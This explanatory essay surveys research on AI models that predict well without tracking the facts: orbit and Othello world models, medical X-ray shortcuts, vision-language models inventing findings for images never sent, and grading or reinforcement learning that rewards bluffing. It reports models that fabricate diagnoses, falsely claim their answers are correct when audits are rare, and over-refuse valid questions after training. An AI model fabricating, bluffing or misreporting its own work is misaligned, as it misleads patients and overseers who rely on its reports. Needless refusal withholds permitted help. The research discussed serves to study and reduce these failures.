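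In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a smaller training set. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A plain next-token model averaged 0.337. Giving the model positions relative to the star, and also training it on how each body moves from one moment to the next, raised the average to 0.544, which is still equivalent to an error of almost 60 degrees.

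### Enough of the board

An experiment with the game Othello suggests why such good predictors can generalise so badly. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so many discs have no effect on which moves are legal at a given moment. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a move-predicting model to write out the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had recovered what they call "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

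They then repeated the probe on pairs of different boards. The transformer scored 0.63 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. The other four types of network showed the same gap.

Training a model to predict the next move directly rewards only the distinctions that change that move. The frog that saw only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs" had the same limitation when it looked for food. A model can predict a planet's next position without working out the force on the planet.

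The rest of the board still matters somewhat in training, however, because a disc that makes no difference now may determine which moves are legal ten turns later, and a transformer can reuse earlier computations at later steps. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that this reuse helps Othello models maintain an internal representation of the board. It attributes the models' bias towards boards with the same legal moves to the part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next move.

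### From Kepler to Newton

The orbit result might reflect a limit of transformers, or just how these researchers set up the training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training setup explains it. They got transformers to represent Newtonian forces by making three changes.

The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than two random words, so it has to learn from data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original model had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's internal code had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

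In smaller trials, the error in this spatial map was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. With ten times as many bins, an equally good map therefore requires about 14 times as much data. Using fewer bins helps, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem.

Ordinary numbers create another difficulty, because small errors feed into later predictions and grow until the predicted planet flies off or falls into the sun. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every training set size the researchers tried.

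These two changes produced a Keplerian model, which represents an orbit as an ellipse, but not a Newtonian one, which represents the force on the planet. When the model was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change limited the model's input to the two latest positions, which raised the R² for the force to 0.999 and lowered the R² for the ellipse to about 0.9.

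The formula for the next position offers a likely explanation. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous position, plus the acceleration times Δt². To predict well, a model that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which for a planet is the force on it divided by its mass. A model that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

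The reply shows that transformers trained on orbits can learn forces, contrary to the broadest reading of the original finding. It also shows that the original model had a poor spatial map. But it supports the narrower claim that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead to Newton's law. The models given longer histories predicted better than the Newtonian one, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked a Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues limited the Newtonian model to two positions because they already knew what form the law takes.

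Their data were also simpler, since every star had the same mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly an unknown star pulls, so the third change would need adjusting to work there. The Keplerian model is also in touch with the facts about orbits, because planets do move in ellipses, but it lacks a quantity that other tasks need.

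### Does the probe test what a model represents?

Liu and colleagues looked for forces in the model's internal activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues observed how a model learned new tasks. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that a probe's high score may reflect the probe's own power, or information already in the input.

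*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can also make the opposite error and miss information that a model holds. This weakens the argument based on the R² of 0.86, because the original transformer predicted positions very precisely and so must have handled them well somewhere.

A model that generalises badly after fine-tuning on 100 examples may lack the relevant information, or it may have the information but rely on something else first. The Othello results suggest the second. On the probe, the transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test, training on the games had given the model no useful information about the board. But when the researchers trained both models to identify which colour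 had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other.

The types of network with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The probe is therefore useful, but it tests how a model adapts, so a poor score doesn't prove that the model fails to represent the facts. Altering a model's internal state and watching the output, the test that Othello-GPT passed, is a better way to find out what the model uses.

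Some AI agents have a separate component that predicts what will happen after each action, and researchers can compare its predictions with events. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) made this comparison for agents that learned to swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart or move a jointed arm. Agents of two designs could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one design, the researchers removed the other trained parts and planned with the predictor alone. In the versions that learned from images, performance on the pendulum and cart tasks dropped sharply, so the other parts had been compensating for a bad predictor. The tasks were narrow, so the result is compatible with theorems showing that sufficiently general agents must learn a world model.

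### Who would pay

Nobody relied on the taxi or orbit models, so their errors harmed no one. If a company used the shortest-route model for navigation, it couldn't tell from the model's 99% success rate in testing what would happen at a closed road. Drivers and passengers would lose time, and the company would later lose customers. But drivers would notice the errors quickly, because they can see when a street isn't there.

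Errors in science can be much harder to notice. MIT reports that people are already trying to use such predictive models for possible drugs, proteins whose structure is unknown, and compounds that no one has made. A laboratory that trusted a false prediction might spend months making a useless compound before an experiment revealed the mistake. Vafa proposes testing models first on problems where the true answer is known, so that the developer would find such failures before anyone else depended on the model.

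## Medical image questions answered without the image

A model can pass a test by using the wrong method to reach correct answers. From 2018 on, researchers found that programs for diagnosing disease from X-rays often relied on signs of where the X-rays came from.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested neural networks for detecting pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could tell these two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a randomly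 chosen one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third institution, in Indiana.

To test whether the different pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on those hospitals' data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia only at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

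*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports a more extreme case from the pandemic. The researchers copied the design of recently published systems, training networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which, a marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of the disease. They warn that even a test at other hospitals can miss a shortcut, because some accidental differences between patients with and without COVID-19, such as how they were positioned, recur there.

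*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions programs that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, so they work best on patients who have already been diagnosed. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts of this kind were a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models.

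### Describing images that nobody sent

Those programs relied on the wrong parts of the image. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in words, can often answer questions about an image without being given the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, from brain scans to licence plates. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable at the time. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time, without saying it was missing or expressing any doubt. The researchers call such an answer a mirage, and they used GPT-5 to judge which answers qualified.

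The models invented details of images they had not been given. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a non-existent chest X-ray and described no abnormalities. Gemini-3-Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people for a missing image of a crowd. When two models were asked to identify the tissue on the same missing slide, one described kidney and the other heart muscle.

A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The rate was lower in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to a message raised it again.

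The invented findings were also often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but answers naming a disease were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers tested only one model, told it that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results do not show how often a patient who forgot to attach a photograph would get such an answer.

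### High scores without images

Developers usually use benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, to measure how well a model understands images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and tended to be highest on medical ones.

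Part of this is luck, because one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 75% of such questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them keeps 67% of its accuracy, even if the text contains no clues. Individual models also varied around the average. In a separate part of the study, Gemini-3-Pro answered 758 of 2,000 expert-level medical questions (37.9%) correctly without the images, about half of the 77.8% it achieved with them.

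But luck can't explain how well one model did without the images. The researchers fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, after removing the images. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

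The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, as the small model had. The model had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, which are no use for treating patients. The result still shows that this benchmark is a mediocre measure, since a system that ignores the X-rays can get a top score.

For *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so random guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without pictures fell to 20%. The original wrong options had apparently helped it guess the right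 one, either because the questions were in its training data or because certain diagnoses tend to appear together. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without pictures, mostly because it declined to answer and refusals counted as errors.

When GPT-5 was given images, its answers depended on them considerably but not reliably. In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. If it had ignored the pictures, it would have given the same answers as before and been right on at most about 17% of the altered questions, the ones it had originally got wrong.

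### Why the score fell when the model was told to guess

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on the questions without images using two prompts. They first used the usual prompt, as if the image were there. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. The model had the same information about the case both times, yet it usually did worse when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with questions from 30 academic subjects, its score was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

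They argue that asking the model to guess makes it more conservative, so it reasons only from what the question openly says. Without that request, they argue, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, such as which kinds of answer tend to be right, and then describes an image that would justify its choice. Another of their experiments is consistent with this explanation. Gemini-3-Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which may have helped it use what it had learned about that benchmark.

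The researchers say this explanation is an inference. They compared the two prompts on only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the conditions differed in more than one way. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find and remove questions that don't need the image. Whatever caused the drop, it means this method will miss some of those questions.

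Asadi and colleagues therefore propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly when given the normal prompt without the image. On three benchmarks, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions. This filter also discards good questions, because models can guess the right answer. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

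### What a model loses by ignoring the image

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) say that models learn to answer without looking at the image because of the training loss. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer. The loss works as in next-token prediction, but uses the probability that the model gave to A.

The best possible model that uses both question and image has an average loss of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is

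H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions, this quantity is small, and the model that ignores images does almost as well as one that uses them on the only measure used in training.

Suppose the training data consist of yes/no questions about X-rays, and the wording alone determines the answer to nine in ten of them. This is plausible, since *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) notes that in chest X-ray data certain phrasings can almost always go with the answer "yes". For the remaining tenth of the questions, both answers are equally likely without the image. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero on every question. If a model ignores the image, its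 loss is still zero on the questions determined by wording, but on the rest it can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, for a loss of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit, and its accuracy is 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%.

On the tenth question, however, the second model is as likely to report a tumour when there is none as when there is one. A doctor would mostly want help with questions like this, because the others hardly require an X-ray.

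With more data of the same kind, a model that ignores the image still does worse by an average of 0.1 bit per question. The total difference grows, reaching 1,000 bits over 10,000 questions, so a procedure that found the best possible model would choose the one that reads images. Ahmed and colleagues make the stronger claim that more data cannot separate the two models, which is strictly true only when the image adds nothing.

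In practice, however, training favours the text, because vision-language models usually start from a language model that has learned a great deal about which answers go with which questions. Once the model can predict most answers from the wording of the question, little error is left to train it to use images better.

The gap between accuracy with and without the image varies widely. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on ten collections of questions about medical images, documents, videos and other material. Without the image, at least one of the five answered 46% of the questions correctly, a figure that includes lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 percentage point in one collection to 77 in another, so a model that ignored the images would do very badly in some collections.

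Their account also covers images that are missing or wrong. Ordinary training data contain no such cases, so the model's responses to them don't affect its loss. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as if it had been shown the kind of image that usually goes with the question. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the model's invented diagnoses are so often serious.

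*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may either answer directly from the text, without representing any image, or form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and describe that. In the second case the representation itself has lost touch with the facts, so removing clues from the questions would not be enough to fix the problem. The researchers call this distinction a hypothesis. They labelled an answer suspicious if the model gave nearly the same one with and without the image, and they could often predict this label from the model's internal activity, even when the model had the image. But an answer can also get this label when the model reads the image correctly and the text happens to suggest the same answer.

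### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose adding the missing situations to the training data. Each question appears four times:

1. With its own image, where the target is the correct answer.
2. With a black image, where the target is a statement that the image is blank.
3. With a wrong image of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
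4. With a wrong image from another field, such as a scanned document, and the same target.

The question stays the same and only the image changes, so the model can no longer tell from the wording whether to answer. The researchers compared several training sets on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mirage columns in this table show how often the model answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question.

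| Further training | Mirages, all invalid images | Mirages, blank | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Refusals on valid images | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 72% | 37% | 2% | 49% |
| Valid images only | 96% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 56% |
| Valid and blank images | 61% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 59% |
| Valid images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 77% | 91% | 72% | 0% | 57% |
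| All four kinds | 6% | 0% | 17% | 22% | 52% |

Ordinary further training on valid images raised accuracy from 49% to 56%, but mirages rose from 45% to 96%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Adding blank images taught the model little more than to recognise a black picture, since it still answered 92% of the time when given a wrong image of the same kind. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't solve the problem either, and it had to be trained on wrong images.

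The full method also has an earlier stage, which trains the link between the model's image and language components to match questions with the right images. Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, repeating some with different random settings, for 15 runs in total. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The AI judge tended to count more answers as mirages than people did, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

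The trained models also refuse some questions they should answer. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to between 3.5% and 25%. In one run of InternVL3-8B, they reached 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to have the most refusals. The right balance depends on how the model is used. A needless refusal wastes a few seconds of a radiologist's time, while an invented finding could lead to the wrong treatment, but a tool that refuses nearly half of all valid scans would not be much use.

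These experiments support the second part of the theory better than the first. The first stage was meant to strengthen the reward for using the image, which should have helped if the main problem were that the loss barely rewards it. But on its own, that stage raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The large drop in that rate came from showing the model situations that its training had left out, much as random walks had prepared the taxi model for detours.

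Wrong images of the same kind remain the hardest case. In the four full runs on Qwen, the mirage rate fell from 74% to below 1% for blank images, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong images of the same kind. A scan filed under the wrong patient's name would be one such image.

### Later tests

Newer models still have the problem. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with matching, wrong and black images. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The rate was 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4, so they answered about 76% and 97% of the invalid inputs. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the judge checked only for signs of uncertainty and was not given the images, so an answer that correctly described a wrong image could count as a mirage.

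When Miah and colleagues asked the same models to answer and also to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the shares fell to about 15% and 24%. These models could often detect the mismatch but didn't mention it unless prompted, so much of their failure was in reporting the mismatch rather than representing it. Weaker models improved much less.

The same researchers built a separate program that compares the question with the image and withholds the model's answer if they don't match. It reduced mirages to 7.5% of all inputs without changing the model. But on ReXVQA, its matching score was no better than chance at distinguishing the right chest X-ray from a different one.

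Poor images are common in practice but harder to study than missing ones. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gradually blurred medical images or added noise to them, and gave three models an "I don't know" option. Only one model, Google's MedGemma, gave confident, correct answers often enough on clear images for a full analysis. When its rate of such answers had fallen to what always giving the same answer could achieve, it still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage.

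In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to check small sets of medical images for anything out of place before attempting a diagnosis. Several models reported anomalies in normal sets.

Removing the whole image tests only whether a model uses the image at all. The pneumonia networks of 2018 would have passed, because their output depended on the X-ray, though not enough on the lungs. A stricter test changes only the signs of disease in the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports such an experiment and states the result in its title.

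Benchmarks can also be designed to require the images. On one such benchmark, *OpenMedReason* (2026) found that blank images reduced the accuracy of all five tested models by roughly 25% and their scores for reasoning quality by 30% to 51%. The models still kept most of their accuracy.

### Who would be harmed

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. The closest evidence is a small survey about AI errors in medicine more generally, which asked for clinicians' experiences and opinions but did not count injuries. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 clinicians for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Of these, 92% had encountered false or unsupported medical output from AI, and 85% thought it could harm patients.

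Asadi and colleagues point out that an upload can fail, or one program can drop an image before passing a request to another. The model may then describe a scan it never received, and that description may go into a report. A false diagnosis of melanoma could lead to fear and an unnecessary biopsy. GPT-5 reported a missing chest X-ray as normal, which would be worse for someone with pneumonia because it could delay treatment.

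A doctor might catch the error, but Ahmed and colleagues note that whoever checks a report often hasn't seen what the model received. Doctors can also be fooled. In a study by researchers at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere, 44% of trainee doctors believed in a disease that an AI system had made up, according to 山下 (2026) on the Japanese news site ITmedia (*AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*).

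The patient would suffer most from such a mistake, and the doctor and hospital would have to deal with the consequences. The developer might not learn of it, because the mistake would not lower the model's benchmark score.

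## Grading that rewards a confident guess

When Gu and colleagues withheld the pictures from their medical questions, GPT-5 scored higher by guessing than GPT-4o did by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward such guessing, and that this is a main reason models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

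The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would cause some errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", or by only repeating documents it had memorised. But it would then predict new text badly, which pretraining penalises. To predict well, it has to give some probability to plausible statements that were not in its training text, and some of those are false.

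Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ.

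Here δ is the gap between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often real ones do. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about a set of birthdays gets about half the quiz wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false.

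Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. Einstein's appears so often that models seldom get it wrong. Other people's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much never appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

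*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as whatever the documents contained, so a true statement missing from them counted as a hallucination. The 2025 paper counts false statements as errors, but it assumes all the training text is true. Actual training text is less reliable, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

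The proof applies to models that have only been pretrained. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, if the people choosing between models valued that.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is right with probability p averages p points by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing never lowers its score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

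Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks each answer on a ten-point scale. Its marking guide suggests that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table show what the models would have scored per 100 questions if each error had lost them one or three points.

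| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the other model. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong.

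The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. One that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

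Some benchmarks already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Refusals carry no penalty, and a score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind the test, reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a later ranking from the firm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

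Artificial Analysis reports that, on the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate (4%). A model can keep its hallucination rate low by declining to answer almost every question, so the two figures need to be read together. In the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Developers' own figures also depend on how they run the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% on launch day. OpenAI also revised the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users.

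### When training teaches a model to bluff

The same incentive can arise in reinforcement learning, where it changes the model directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies tasks in which a checker can confirm one answer but not its opposite. Tests can show that a program has a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that it has none. Test-based training therefore rewards a model for calling a faulty program "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug.

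The main experiments used small logic puzzles. Each puzzle has some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. It can prove a "yes" by writing out the steps and a "no" by listing everything that does follow. To imitate the situation in coding tasks, the researchers deliberately gave some reward for a "yes" without a valid proof.

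| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes", with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Yes", without a valid proof | b |
| "No", with a list the checker accepts | r |
| "No", with a list the checker rejects | 0 |

If the goal doesn't follow, no valid proof exists, so "yes" is a bluff that pays b every time. "No" pays r only if the model gets the list right, which happens with probability p, so on average it pays pr. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Honesty should therefore survive if pr is greater than b, or

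pr/b > 1.

One of the models got 77% of its lists right before this training. If a bluff scores 0.5, a correct list has to score more than 0.5/0.77 = 0.65 for that model's honest answers to score higher on average than bluffs.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition in seven set-ups with small models. Four used logic puzzles, two used Python functions with and without bugs, and one used school mathematics, where the guaranteed reward was for answering "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time on the items where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. In six of the set-ups, they also found a ratio between 0.60 and 0.95 at which every run collapsed.

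When pr/b started just below 1, a model could still recover by getting better at the task. The checker rewards only correct lists, so practice raises p, and honesty returns if pr/b passes 1 before the model stops making honest attempts. At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs of one model fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. In comparison runs, a lottery rewarded a "no" at random, whether or not the list was right, with the average reward kept at its starting level. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in every lottery run but survived in five of the runs with a checker.

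The simple condition leaves out the items on which the bluffer's answer is true. "Correct" is the right answer for a sound program, and training a model to give that answer there also makes it more likely to give it for a faulty one. The full condition is p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of this effect and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards items on which the model still varies between the two answers. The effect weakens as the model settles on the right answer for sound programs, which explains why honesty in some code models with a ratio above 1 first fell almost to zero and then began to recover.

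The reward for the honest answer can also be too high. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs in correct programs. They called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. It worked better to start with a high reward, so that the model's skill improved, and then lower it. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models given the lower reward from the start.

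The collapsed models still represented the truth, at least on the easier puzzles. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the original model and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed ones. Given a random puzzle whose goal followed and a random one whose goal didn't, the probe scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores had all shifted towards "yes", so with its old cut-off the probe misclassified most of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. The models' reports therefore lost touch with the facts much more than their representations did, though this doesn't settle whether the models still used the information.

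### Models that mark their own work

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a related experiment that Pin-Yu Chen, colleagues at IBM and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In their "audited self-grading" game, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, and those reports were checked only some of the time. When audits were infrequent, models learned to claim that their answers were correct whether or not they were. Nobody told them to cheat, but they came across the false claim by chance, received a reward for it and then made it more often.

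A simple version of such a game shows why rare audits can fail. Suppose a system earns one point for claiming "correct" if nobody checks the claim, and nothing for admitting a mistake. An audit happens with probability a, and the system loses c points if the audit catches a false claim. A false claim then earns (1 − a) − ac points on average, which is more than admitting the mistake earns unless c is at least (1 − a)/a. If audits cover one answer in ten, the penalty has to be at least 9 points. Since auditors can rarely check everything, the penalty for a false claim has to be much larger than the reward for a true one.

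IBM Research describes the problem as broader than reward hacking, because it can arise even when the reward is correctly specified. That seems wrong for this game, since a reward that gives points for unchecked claims of success doesn't correctly specify success. More worryingly, models that had learned one exploit tended to discover others more quickly, and training a new model on a cheating model's outputs made the new one cheat more.

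Similar behaviour appears when another model does the grading. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on written marking criteria increasingly claimed that its responses met the criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. The judge could still give such responses high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers told a judge to regrade the responses, give no credit for the claims alone, and quote supporting text for each criterion.

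Partial audits can be useful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small model trained to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two. Ordinary training raised the reward while the share of fully correct answers fell. Using audits to correct the reward raised correctness, even with an audit probability of 25%.

### Would better grading be enough?

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't test whether new scoring rules would reduce hallucination. Accuracy scores don't seem to decide every release, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the company's own comparison showed it was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini. But the incentive to guess still matters when a developer has to explain such a drop to customers who compare models by accuracy.

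The school-mathematics runs by Bottman and Oblomkov show that a large penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering almost entirely. The model earned 1 point for a right answer, earned 0 for "I don't know" and lost points for a wrong answer. It was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 points. The ratios they report imply that one run had a penalty of about 3 points, and that model kept answering. In the two runs with a penalty of about 9 points, the models ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

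Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of nine points for t = 0.9. A model that could identify its safest answers would have kept giving them, and there were presumably plenty on school mathematics. This model instead learned to claim ignorance on almost every question. It was a small model, and the result may not carry over to large ones, but it shows that a penalty can move a model from overstating what it knows to understating it.

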